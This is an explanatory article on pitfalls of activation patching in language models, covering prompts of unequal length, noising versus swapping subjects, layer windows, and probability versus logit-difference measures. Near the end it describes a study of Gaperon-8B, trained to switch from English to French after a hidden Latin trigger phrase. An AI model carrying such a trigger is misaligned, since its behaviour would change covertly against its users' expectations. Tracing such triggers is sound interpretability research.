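# Pitfalls of activation patching between prompts that differ in length and wording

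## How activation patching works and what it assumes about the two prompts

Activation patching is a technique for finding which internal parts of a neural network an output depends on. A researcher runs a language model on one prompt and stores some of the numbers it computes on the way to its answer. The researcher then runs the model on a second prompt and overwrites the corresponding numbers with the stored ones. If the answer to the second prompt moves toward the answer to the first, the overwritten part carried information that the answer depends on. Other names include causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation.

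Researchers often want to use activation patching to diagnose a model's errors. For example, a model may answer a question correctly when the question stands alone but incorrectly when a misleading remark comes before it. Patching between the two runs should show where in the model the right answer is lost. But the standard procedure assumes that the two prompts line up token for token, and these don't because one has an added remark.

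### What there is to copy

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors, one layer at a time. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, picture the computation as a grid, with token positions along one side and layers along the other. The state at each point of the grid is a running total, to which every layer adds two contributions:

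state after this layer = state after the previous layer + attention + MLP

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. The attention part has several attention heads, each of which fetches information from the current position and the ones before it. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on one position at a time. Information therefore travels between positions only through attention, and only from earlier tokens to later ones. After the last layer, the model computes its next-token scores from a single vector, the state at the last position.

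### Three runs and one number

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, explain the procedure with two landmarks. It takes three runs:

1. In the source run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher stores its internal states.
2. In the target run, the model processes "The Colosseum is in", and the researcher records the output.
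3. In the patched run, the model processes "The Colosseum is in" again, but at one chosen site the researcher replaces the state with the stored one. A site is a layer and a token position, or a component there, such as one attention head. Everything downstream of the site recomputes from the altered state.

If the model now answers "Paris", the patched site carried the identity of the landmark. Repeating the third run for every site gives a map of effects over the grid. Zhang and Nanda require the swapped-in name to have as many tokens as the original, so that every position has a counterpart. (Meng and colleagues made their failing run differently, by adding random noise to the subject's embeddings, a choice with consequences of its own.)

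The patched run usually lands somewhere between the other two, so the effect needs a scale. The model gives each possible next token a raw score, its logit. The logit difference, LD for short, is here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", which equals the log odds between the two answers. Recovery is the share of the gap between target and source run that the patch closes:

recovery = (LD patched − LD target) / (LD source − LD target)

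For example, if the logit difference is +5 in the source run, −3 in the target run and −1 in the patched run, the patch has closed 2 of the 8 units between the target and source runs, so recovery is 0.25. A recovery of 0 means the patch didn't change the logit difference, and 1 means it closed the full gap. Some experiments measure probability instead, and this can change which activations appear important.

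A patch can reveal only what differs between the two prompts, so it misses any processing they share. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with a question about the Colosseum. Pairing it with the same question about the Louvre locates the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, while pairing it with its Italian translation locates the parts that store the language. The method therefore works best when the prompts differ only in the respect under study. Adding a misleading remark before a question makes a poor pair because it changes the prompt's length, tone and vocabulary as well as any pressure it puts on the answer.

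### Good states into a failing run, bad states into a working one

Either run can serve as the source, but the two directions are not symmetric. Copying a state from the run that answers correctly into the run that fails tests whether that state is enough to restore the correct answer. Heimersheim and Nanda call this denoising. Noising copies a state from the failing run into the working one, and tests whether the model needs the original state to keep the correct answer.

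Heimersheim and Nanda show why with a toy circuit in which components A and B feed a component C, and only C feeds the output. In the AND version, C produces the right answer only if A and B are both in their good state. In the OR version, one is enough. The table gives the recovery for each patch. The last column, for A and B patched together, follows from the same logic.

| Circuit | Direction | A alone | B alone | C alone | A and B together |
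|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | good state into failing run | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| AND | bad state into working run | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OR | good state into failing run | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OR | bad state into working run | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the AND circuit, spoiling A alone breaks the output, but repairing A alone does nothing because B is still bad. In the OR circuit, repairing A alone restores the output, but spoiling A alone does nothing because B is enough. A researcher who patches one component at a time in one direction will therefore miss both inputs in one of the two circuits, and the resulting map won't show that they are missing. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove the general version in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* and add a third kind of wiring, in which the contributions of A and B add up and patching in either direction finds both.

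Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give the disagreement a formula. The effect of spoiling a component in the working run equals the effect of repairing it in the failing run plus an interaction term:

interaction = Y(working) − Y(failing, A repaired) − Y(working, A spoiled) + Y(failing)

Here Y is the output. If Y is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one, the interaction in the toy circuits is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for AND and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for OR. If A and B each contribute half of the answer, it is 1 − ½ − ½ + 0 = 0.

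Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction can be no larger than a product of three quantities: how far the change of prompt moves the component, how far it moves everything that bypasses the component, and how sharply the function computed by the rest of the network curves between those states. The first two are small when the prompts are nearly identical. On a subject-verb agreement task where one word switches between singular and plural, the two patching directions ranked the attention heads almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.996. In GPT-2 XL, the correlation was only 0.10 on a task that involves completing a year with a later one, where the paired prompts differ more. A bare question and the same question after a paragraph of context presumably differ even more, so the two directions may not agree there.

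Trained models do contain such wiring to some degree. In GPT-2 small, Chen and colleagues sorted connections into the three kinds and then removed one or two at a time. Removing one OR connection changed little, while removing one AND connection did about as much damage as removing two. The OR connections mostly joined components that do the same job, and the AND connections joined components that do different, jointly necessary jobs. But the additive connections contributed most to the output, which suggests that pure AND and OR connections are extremes rather than the norm. Backups also compensate only partly. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup made up about 70% of a lost contribution, so the original component would still show at roughly 30% of its strength.

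Larger models can combine both structures when recalling one fact. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 2,000 facts each. They replaced the inputs to individual layers with states from a wrong subject to see which layers the right subject had to pass through. The paths averaged 5.91 layers in Llama and 7.97 in Qwen, counting the embedding, and every layer on a path was necessary to it. Yet a different set of layers also sufficed in 80.1% and 82.7% of cases, respectively. They leave open whether the models ever use those alternative paths in an undisturbed run.

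### Two ways for a map to mislead

A *false localized picture* is a map that puts the loss of an answer at a few sites when the unaltered model does not lose it there. The AND circuit produces one when the researcher copies good states into the failing run. In this schematic map, each cell gives the recovery from replacing what one layer adds at one position:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Last position |
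|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Layer 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | **1.0** (C) |
| Layer 1 | 0.0 (A) | 0.0 (B) | 0.0 |

The map shows the whole effect at C, even though C worked correctly on bad inputs and the answer was already lost at A and B. The map would look the same if ten jointly necessary inputs were spread over the prompt.

A *false diffuse picture* is a map that shows weak or widespread effects when a few sites are responsible. Let A and B now be redundant, let both write directly to the output with no C in between, and copy bad states into the working run:

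| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Last position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 3 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 (B) |
| Layer 2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 (A) |
| Layer 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

A and B carry the whole answer, but the effects of patching them do not stand out from the slight disturbances that patching causes elsewhere. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) attributes this problem to the counterfactual idea of causation, under which an effect does not depend on either of two causes if each would have been enough alone.

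In both toy cases, patching in the opposite direction exposes A and B, and so does patching them together. Joint patches are the more direct check, but testing every combination can take a lot of compute. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and many more triples. Researchers also can't work out the joint effect by adding up single effects. On a task where GPT-2 small must pick which of two people receives an object, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that spoiling all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, less than spoiling only the 26 heads of the known circuit did.

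### When a patch has to reproduce the source answer

At certain sites, the result of a patch is known in advance. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) call these sites complete cuts. There are two kinds.

One kind of patch replaces the states at every position in one layer with those from the source run. The next layer's states depend on nothing else that differs between the runs, so every later layer repeats the source run, through to the final answer, and recovery is exactly 1. This argument requires the prompts to have equal length, aligned positions and the same padding (the filler tokens that bring prompts to a common length). Otherwise some states have no counterpart, or the later layers use different position numbers.

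The other kind is a single state, the last layer's output at the last position, which Tanyel and Ayvaz call the readout. Only a normalisation step and the conversion into token scores come after it, and neither uses attention, so no information from other positions can enter. Replacing the readout therefore always reproduces the source answer, whatever the lengths of the two prompts.

Patching a complete cut should give a recovery of 1, up to rounding, so any other value means there is a bug in the code. The result gives no evidence about location, because it would be the same however the model worked. For the same reason, a layer-by-layer plot of recovery at the last token must end at 1.

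Most published maps patch one position in one layer, which Tanyel and Ayvaz call a partial cut. Later layers still draw on the unpatched positions, so the patched run is a mixture of two prompts. In one of their examples, Qwen2.5-0.5B judges two versions of a film review that differ in an adjective and a verb. Patching either word alone at layer 2 moved the answer about half as far as patching the whole layer. In Pythia-410m, patching the adjective and verb positions together gave a recovery of 120.3% at layer 14 and 121.7% at layer 15, so the mixture moved the answer further than the complete source prompt does. This happened in only one of seven models, but it shows that recoveries at partial cuts are not shares of a fixed total.

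### What added context does to the guarantee

If a 30-token remark is placed before a 20-token question, token 1 of the question moves to position 31, token 2 to position 32, and so on. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) states the general rule that a prefix of length m shifts prompt token i to position i + m. A rule that maps source positions to corresponding target positions is called a token alignment. The alignment in this example is easy to write down, but it covers only 20 of the longer prompt's 50 positions.

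We can copy the bare question's states into the longer prompt at all 20 matching positions of a middle layer. The remark's 30 states stay in place, and attention in every later layer can still read from them. If recovery is 0.6, the missing 0.4 might reflect what later layers still take from the remark, or a mismatch that the patch itself introduced. GPT-2, for example, adds a position vector to each token's embedding at the start, so a state copied from position 1 to position 31 carries traces of the wrong position. If we patch in the other direction, the remark's 30 states have no matching positions in the shorter prompt.

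A remark placed after the question causes a different problem. Each token's state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the states at the question's positions are identical in the two runs, and patching them changes nothing. A map of patching effects would show zeros across the question even if the model relies on it heavily.

Even a small edit can make two prompts differ in length. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), changing the size of a reward or the length of a delay often changed the token count. The problem also affects averages over many prompts. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) points out that adding up scores position by position works only if every example has the same number of tokens and each position plays the same role in every example.

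When a bare question is paired with its longer version, replacing a whole layer is therefore no longer guaranteed to reproduce the source answer exactly, and the readout is the only site where patching has a known result. Placing 30 tokens of neutral filler in front of the bare question makes the lengths match and restores the guarantee. But the source run then includes the filler, and if the filler itself shifts the answer, the map will show the difference between the effects of the filler and the remark instead of the loss the researcher set out to explain.

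## Noising or swapping the subject of a factual sentence

Prompts about simple facts avoid the problem of unequal length, because a researcher can change the subject and leave every other token in place. Two common ways to change it are adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens and replacing the subject with another of the same kind. These methods can give different results. In GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, noise made the recall of facts look concentrated in a few middle layers, but most of that concentration disappeared when researchers swapped the subjects instead.

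### A peak in the middle layers

Meng and colleagues wanted to know where GPT-2 XL retrieves a fact such as the location of the Space Needle. They used 1,000 prompts about facts that the model gets right, each ending just before the answer. For the failing run they kept the prompt and spoiled its subject:

noised embedding = embedding + ε

Each component of the noise ε comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 3σ, where σ is the standard deviation of token embeddings over a sample of text. Each prompt received ten fresh samples of noise. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.47%.

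They then copied states from the undisturbed run back into the noised one. Restoring a whole state helped most at the last position in the late layers, unsurprisingly, and at the last token of the subject, where restoring the state at layer 15 raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points.

Next, they restored the MLP and attention contributions separately. A single MLP layer had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. The best such window, centred on layer 17 at the last subject token, raised the probability to 15.0%. As a recovery, that is

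(15.0 − 8.47) / (27.0 − 8.47) = 0.35

Attention at the same token contributed only 1.6 points. Meng and colleagues hypothesised that the middle MLP layers look up facts about a subject while the model processes the subject's last token, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also used this finding to choose which layer to edit when changing a fact, though whether a successful edit confirms the location is a separate dispute.

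The average map hides some exceptions, where the decisive token came before the last word of the subject's name. For a prompt about the maker of Windows Media Player it was "Windows", and for one about the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric it was "Mitsubishi".

Meng and colleagues tested whether the form of the noise mattered. They tried a uniform distribution, a normal distribution matched to the real spread of embeddings, and noise that also covered the token after the subject. The peak at the last subject token remained. But every test used noise, so this didn't establish whether the peak depended on using noise at all.

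### The same kind of fact with swapped subjects

Zhang and Nanda built 145 pairs of factual prompts with equal token counts and different answers. One pair was "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of", which both have 11 tokens. Each prompt served once as the source and once as the target. They restored five adjacent MLP layers at a time at the last subject token, and repeated the procedure with three-standard-deviation noise in place of the swapped prompt.

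The effects formed a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak nearly vanished with swapping. Across the window sizes tested, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapping, and the contrast appeared in both probability and logit difference. GPT-2 Large, a smaller model in the same family, showed a similar contrast.

The different starting points that the two methods give the target run can't alone explain the gap. Suppose the logit difference between Paris and Kyoto is +7 in the source run, 0 after noise and −7 after the swap, when Kyoto has the higher logit. Suppose also that a window of layers contributes +1, 0 and −1 in these three runs, and that the contributions of different layers add up. Restoring the window then gives a recovery of 1/7 under noise and 2/14 under swapping, which are equal. A gap of two to five times therefore suggests that the layers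 interact, or that noise does something other than cleanly erase the subject.

Comparing the noise and swap maps shows that the choice of method matters, but it can't show which map is closer to the truth. Zhang and Nanda don't call the noise result an illusion. The noise map is too localized if GPT-2 XL spreads the retrieval of a fact over many layers, and the swap map is too diffuse if retrieval happens mostly in a few middle layers.

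### Tasks on which noise gives the flatter map

Swapping sometimes concentrates the effects more than noising does. Zhang and Nanda also tested arithmetic in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Each prompt contained two solved problems and a third for the model to complete, and they either noised the two numbers in the last problem or replaced them with random ones. They then restored one MLP layer at a time at the last token. For addition and subtraction, swapping concentrated the effects more, by a factor of up to four. For multiplication, the two methods nearly agreed.

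Another case uses GPT-2 small and prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17", which the model should continue with a number above 45. When Zhang and Nanda replaced 45 with 01, patching singled out a handful of attention heads, most of which earlier studies had found with finer methods. Patching with noise gave a scattered map and picked out few of the same heads. Judged against the earlier studies, the noise map was misleadingly diffuse.

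Noising the subject can make attention layers seem to differ less in their importance for factual recall in GPT-2 XL. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) replaces the subject's embeddings with a constant vector instead of adding noise. It trains this constant to maximize how much of the correct answer's probability the restored component recovers. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability with the constant, while the highest peak with noise was 20.2%. For windows centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise.

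The training rewards recovery, so it may inflate the 42.6%. It can't explain the lower values in layers 15 to 23, because it pushes those up too. Within one model and one kind of task, then, noise produced a sharper MLP peak than swapping did, and a blurrier attention peak than a learned constant did.

### States that the network never meets

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the network into off-distribution states, which never arise from real text, and that later layers then behave abnormally. The evidence comes from GPT-2 small and sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the right answer is Mary. Attention heads called Name Movers copy a name from earlier in the sentence into the answer. S-Inhibition heads make the Name Movers less likely to copy the name that occurs twice.

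Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", either with noise or by replacing it with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. On uncorrupted sentences, the Name Mover heads placed 0.58 of their attention on the right name. After the replacement, the pattern was the same with the two names exchanged. Under noise, attention to the original right name fell to 0.26, and the other name received 0.21.

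The split attention is weak evidence on its own, because an intact mechanism might also divide its attention if noise hides which name occurs twice. Zhang and Nanda found stronger evidence by restoring the S-Inhibition heads to their values from the undisturbed run. Recovery in logit difference, where 1 is the full gap, was 1.04 under swapping but only 0.49 under noise. The Name Movers' attention also returned almost to normal under swapping but not under noise. If noise had only removed the information that the S-Inhibition heads carry, restoring them should have worked about equally well in both cases.

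One head in the first layer normally helps the model by signalling that a name has occurred before. Under noise, patching suggested that this head harmed the answer, and its usual attention pattern had largely disappeared. Because it is in the first layer, the head reads the noised embedding directly.

Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative. It concerns names in GPT-2 small, so applying it to facts in GPT-2 XL is an inference. To test it there, one could check whether the heads that read from the subject keep their normal attention patterns in the noised run.

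Like adding noise, copying single coordinates between natural states can create unnatural ones, as Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius r around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from the state (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc because it is r√2 from the origin.

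Swapping a subject avoids unnatural inputs, but the patched run still combines states from two prompts. Grant and colleagues therefore distinguish harmless departures from natural activations, which don't affect later layers, from harmful ones, which activate pathways that stay inactive on natural inputs. A harmful departure can even produce the expected answer through the wrong pathway. By this standard, the evidence against noise is that the later heads in the name task responded differently to it, because unusual embeddings alone could be harmless.

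### How much noise to add

Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the method is very sensitive to the noise level. With slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, a model may still give the right answer, which leaves nothing to restore. Heimersheim and Nanda give no figures, but Meng and colleagues had found the same problem using noise with a standard deviation of 1σ, where the gap between the two runs was too small to trace.

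Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, measured the effect of the noise level in a newer model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, each layer has 128 small networks called experts in place of one MLP, and sends each token through only eight of them. They noised the subject and restored the contribution of one expert in layer 44 at the last position. The final column below gives the gain from restoration divided by the fall that the noise caused.

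| Noise, in standard deviations | Fall in logit difference | Gain from restoring the expert | Gain as a share of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.26 | 0.098 | 0.078 |
| 2 | 4.91 | 0.406 | 0.083 |
| 3 | 5.70 | 0.459 | 0.081 |
| 4 | 6.00 | 0.478 | 0.080 |

As the noise rose from one to four standard deviations, the gain grew almost fivefold but stayed at about 8% of the fall. An unscaled map made with weak noise can therefore make a site look unimportant even though its recovery is the same as under strong noise. The result covers only one expert, which Lu and colleagues had selected using noise of three standard deviations. Testing whether the noise level also changes which sites stand out would require repeating the whole map at several levels and comparing recoveries.

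### Restoring several layers at once

Both factual maps of GPT-2 XL depend on another choice, the joint patching of adjacent MLP layers. Researchers call this a sliding window, because they move a block of layers up the network and record one effect for each place where it stops. Zhang and Nanda compared the joint effect with the sum of the effects of patching the same layers one at a time. Under noise, with probability as the measure, the ratios of the peaks were:

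| Layers in the window | Joint peak divided by summed peak |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 1.59 |

Patching single layers gave only a weak peak at layer 15, so the window made the concentration look much stronger. Zhang and Nanda suggest two reasons. The first is that if we restore only layer 16, layer 17 still reads a mostly noised state and adds a wrong contribution, which a window covering both layers would replace. The second is that several layers may do something together that none can do alone, as in the AND circuit of the toy example.

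A window also limits how precisely the map can locate an effect. If layer 16 alone produced the effect, every five-layer window containing it would show the effect, and the map would have a plateau five layers wide. A window can therefore make a peak both taller and broader than it would be in a single-layer map.

The single-layer map may still be wrong. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) reports single-layer patches in Llama 2 13B whose average effect was close to zero at every depth. The paper notes that the process could involve many components, or could be concentrated in a way the patches failed to detect. It proposes tests to tell these apart, including patching several consecutive layers.

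Hochman and colleagues found that the layers a fact needs in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B are often not adjacent, so a window of five neighbouring layers can miss some of them. It would be most informative to report single-layer effects, their sums and the joint effects side by side, and to test sets of non-adjacent layers too.

Even one layer can be too coarse a unit. The maps for Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral 8x7B both showed an effect at the level of the layer, but only the effect in Qwen came largely from a single expert. The expert that Lu and colleagues selected in layer 44 of Qwen accounted for 51.4% of the average effect of restoring the whole expert block. Mixtral sends each token through two of eight experts per layer. The expert they selected there did worse than the other active expert, but the pair that the model had used did better than other pairs on average.

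### When noise is the practical choice

Noising the subject has an advantage when prompts are hard to match. It keeps the token count fixed, so replacing a whole layer should still reproduce the source answer. It also needs no second prompt, whereas a swap needs a closely matched pair. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* points out that someone has to design such pairs separately for each task.

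*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) shows where noise helps. The study traces how an analyst's presentation within a prompt affects a model's numerical estimate. The researchers added noise of three standard deviations to the embeddings of the entire presentation and restored states in different parts of the prompt across 64 layers, averaging over ten noise draws. A swap would have needed another presentation of the same length that differed only in the relevant respect. Zhang and Nanda prefer swaps but accept noise where tokens don't align or no similar word exists.

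The same approach could work for a misleading remark before a question. Noising the remark's 30 tokens keeps the question at its original positions. But the map would also include any disturbance the unreadable tokens cause, as it would with neutral filler. A simple control is to check whether the model answers the question as well after the noised remark as it does without the remark.

### What a swap cannot reveal

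Activation patching can't detect processing that is the same for both prompts, and swapping in a similar subject leaves much of it unchanged. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, Joe Biden replaces Angela Merkel in a sentence about which country the person leads. Patching between these prompts can't find components that encode that the subject is a political leader or that the answer should be a country.

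This could also explain the missing peak in GPT-2 XL. The Eiffel Tower and Kinkakuji Temple are both famous landmarks. If middle layers mainly establish what kind of thing the subject is, swapping one landmark for another would preserve that information, so restoring the original middle-layer activations would change little. Noise would corrupt the information about the subject's type as well as its name. The higher peak with noise would then reflect a real process, but one used for many facts rather than specifically for retrieving Paris.

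Zhang and Nanda's experiments don't separate this explanation from the off-distribution one. A more varied set of swaps could, such as replacing the Eiffel Tower with another landmark, then with a person or a company whose name has the same number of tokens. If the peak returned only for the more distant subjects, shared processing would be the likelier cause. If it appeared only with noise, that would support the suspicion that noise disturbs the network. A drawback of the distant swaps is that a sentence that places a person "in the city of" somewhere may itself be unusual.

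The choice of token to corrupt also matters, because no single change to a sentence exposes every component that the answer needs. In the name task, corrupting the second "John" missed most of the Name Movers. When Zhang and Nanda instead corrupted the first two names and left the later "John" in place, they found all three by swapping, with logit difference as the measure, and also by adding noise.

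### Repeats on newer models

Zhang and Nanda worked with models of up to 6 billion parameters, all from 2021 or earlier, so their results shouldn't be assumed to hold for language models in general. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), Choe, Cho and colleagues repeated the noise experiment on 17 models. GPT and Llama models again showed strong effects in early MLP layers at the last subject token. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models distilled into Qwen, the strongest effects were in early attention layers.

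A follow-up test complicates the Qwen result. Choe and colleagues restored a state and then put the noised contribution of selected layers back in, which should have shrunk the effect of the restoration if those layers carried it. The effect shrank for the early MLP layers in GPT and Llama, but hardly at all for the early attention layers in Qwen. They attribute this to the test not fully suppressing attention, and setting attention's output to zero over five consecutive layers supported its role. But the mismatch could also mean that the noise map overstates how much depends on those layers.

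*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied the same noise rule to models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The peak was again in early-to-middle MLP layers at the last subject token, but it was weaker. Disabling MLP layers pointed to the same region, so the evidence for this location doesn't come from noise alone.

Hochman and colleagues swapped in subjects of equal token count, and their results partly agree with the original account. For most facts, the state at the subject contained everything the model needed by the early-to-middle layers. But several separate layers helped build that state, which fits the flat map under swapping better than a single narrow peak. None of these studies compared noise and swaps on the same facts, so Zhang and Nanda's central comparison has not been directly repeated on a model from 2025 or 2026.

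*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison on a different task. It studies Gaperon-8B, which its developers had trained to switch from English to French after a nine-token Latin phrase. The researchers replaced the phrase's embeddings with either random noise or the embeddings of common English words such as "the" and "of". Both replacements keep the token count fixed, but common words also give the model familiar inputs. Under noise, the model produced repeated characters, code fragments or other degenerate text in 6 of 10 test cases.

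Kulumba and colleagues then restored the state at the last position, one layer at a time. At layers 7, 15 and 31, recovery under the two methods differed by no more than about three percentage points. At layer 3, recovery was 1% when the phrase was noised and 47% when it was swapped for common words. They attribute the gap to the attention heads in layers 4 to 7, which still read from the corrupted phrase. Noise gave these heads unusable input, so they couldn't complete the signal at the last position. By layer 7 that position already held the signal, so the state of the phrase no longer mattered much.

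Noise therefore made the signal seem to reach the last position more abruptly than it did with common words, a mild case of false localization. The later part of the map was reliable. This fits Zhang and Nanda's suspicion that noise is most harmful in the early layers. It also suggests a check for any noise map that takes little compute, which is to repeat a few layers, including some below the peak, with common words in place of the noise.

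## Measuring recovery by probability or by logit difference

Patching the same sites between the same prompts can give different results depending on how the answer is measured. Many studies track the probability of the right answer, while others track the logit difference between the right answer and a particular wrong one. Zhang and Nanda compared these measures on the name task and on factual recall, and found that the choice changed which attention heads and which words of the prompt stood out.

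### A head that probability misses

In the name task, usually called indirect object identification, the Name Mover heads help GPT-2 small complete "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Two other heads, the Negative Name Movers 10.7 and 11.10 (layer number, then head number), lower the logit for "Mary".

With the second "John" swapped for "Mary" in the target prompt, Zhang and Nanda restored one head at a time to its state from the original sentence. Restoring a Negative Name Mover should make "Mary" less likely. They counted a head as detected if its effect was two standard deviations from the mean effect of all heads. With probability as the measure, the mean was 0.003 and the standard deviation was 0.015, so a harmful head had to score below

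0.003 − 2 × 0.015 = −0.027

But "Mary" had an average probability of only 0.03 in the target run. A probability can't drop below 0, so no head could score below −0.03. To cross the threshold, a head had to cut the probability from 0.03 to 0.003 or less. Head 11.10 scored −0.022, so it missed the threshold even though it cut the probability by almost three quarters, to about 0.008. Logit difference has no such floor, and it detected both heads.

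The floor depends on how thoroughly the prompt change removes the right answer. When Zhang and Nanda noised the second "John" instead, "Mary" kept an average probability of 0.13, and they found both negative heads using probability. When they replaced all three names with unrelated ones, the probability of "Mary" fell to 0.0005. They then found neither head using probability, but could still find them using logit difference.

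Heimersheim and Nanda warn that finding half of the helpful components and none of the harmful ones may look like full recovery. For example, suppose the helpful heads add 8 to the logit difference and the harmful ones subtract 4, so the gap between the runs is 4. Restoring half of the helpful heads closes the whole gap. Measuring probability can hide harmful components in this way when one prompt puts a misleading remark before the question. If the remark lowers the right answer's probability to 1%, patching can lower it by at most one more percentage point, so sites that lower it further barely show up on a probability map.

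### How probability sharpens a map

If a patch adds Δ to the right answer's logit and leaves the other logits alone, then

new odds = old odds × e^Δ

The change in probability therefore depends on the starting probability. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. For example, it raises a probability of 0.2% to 1.5% and a probability of 27% to 73%.

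Measuring recovery by probability exaggerates the differences between sites when the right answer starts out unlikely, as it does in most failing runs. Suppose the answer starts at 1%, and two sites add 1 and 3 to its logit. The first raises the probability to 2.7% and the second to 16.9%. The second effect is three times as large in logits but more than nine times as large in probability. A probability map can therefore make one site seem to dominate a process that is spread across several.

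The factual-recall maps of GPT-2 XL differ in this direction. Zhang and Nanda extended their five-layer patches from the last subject token to every position. They summed the effects over all layers at the last subject token and divided by the same sum for the middle subject tokens. The table gives the resulting ratios.

| Change to the subject | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
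|---|---|---|
| Swapped | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noised | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With noise corruption, the choice of measure also affects which tokens score highest. Zhang and Nanda found that probability favoured the last subject token in GPT-J too. Meng and colleagues used probability when they reported a peak at that token, so part of the peak may come from the measure. The curve of the odds formula could explain the difference between the measures, although Zhang and Nanda didn't test this.

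Dividing by a small probability exaggerates a peak even more. An earlier study of arithmetic in GPT-J divided changes in probability partly by the right answer's probability in the target run. When Zhang and Nanda repeated this with swapped numbers, they got an extremely pronounced peak because the right answer's probability in that run was usually tiny.

A yes-or-no measure can also create sharp steps in the results. *Where Knowledge Collides* (Pham, Borkakoty and Hou, 2026) studies models that learn contradictory biographies, such as two universities for one person, and tests whether patching can switch the answer from one to the other. The paper defines the effect as a change in probability but reports how often the answer flips. In GPT-2 XL, the answer flipped in 23.5% of cases when patching the best single attention layer, at most 14.6% when patching the top five heads of one layer,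 and 77.2% when patching 30 heads chosen across layers. Pham and colleagues conclude that many heads share the decision.

Several heads may plausibly share an effect, but a flip rate can't show how evenly they share it. Suppose the wrong answer leads by 3.2 logits and patching each of ten heads shifts the logit difference by 0.5 toward the right answer. Patching any six heads leaves the answer unchanged, and adding a seventh flips it. The seventh head looks decisive even though all ten contribute equally. The logit difference would show this, because it would rise by 0.5 with each head.

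### Two patches with the same logit difference

Logit difference has a different weakness, which a small example with three possible answers can show. Let the logits be, in order, those of the right answer, the wrong answer that the prompt suggests, and one other answer:

- Target run: (1, 5, 4)
- Source run: (5, 1, 4)
- Patched run: (1, 1, 4)

The logit difference is −4 in the target run, +4 in the source run and 0 in the patched run, so recovery is

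(0 − (−4)) / (4 − (−4)) = 0.50

To get a probability, we raise e to the power of each logit and divide by the sum over all three answers. The right answer's probability is 0.013 in the target run, 0.721 in the source run and 0.045 in the patched run. Recovery by probability is therefore

(0.045 − 0.013) / (0.721 − 0.013) ≈ 0.05

The patch removed the wrong answer without restoring the right one. The model would now give the third answer, with a probability of 0.91.

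A second patch that restores the right answer's logit but leaves the wrong answer's logit unchanged would give (5, 5, 4). The table compares the recovery from the two patches. The last row uses KL divergence, which measures how much two whole probability distributions differ.

| Measure | Wrong answer lowered: (1, 1, 4) | Right answer raised: (5, 5, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 0.50 | 0.50 |
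| Logit of the right answer | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Log probability of the right answer | 0.31 | 0.87 |
| Probability of the right answer | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| KL divergence from the source run | 0.42 | 0.83 |

Logit difference doesn't distinguish these patches. The simplest remedy is to report both answers' logits as well as their difference. The zero point of logits is arbitrary, because adding the same number to all of them leaves every probability unchanged. It therefore helps to subtract the average logit first or to report log probabilities.

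Heimersheim and Nanda are especially worried about patches that simply damage the model. The target run usually favours the wrong answer strongly, so any damage that brings the two answers' logits closer together will raise the logit difference. If the two runs have opposite logit differences of the same size, as in the example, a patch that removes the preference scores 0.50. A researcher could then mistake damage at one site for a local cause, or damage at many sites for a diffuse one.

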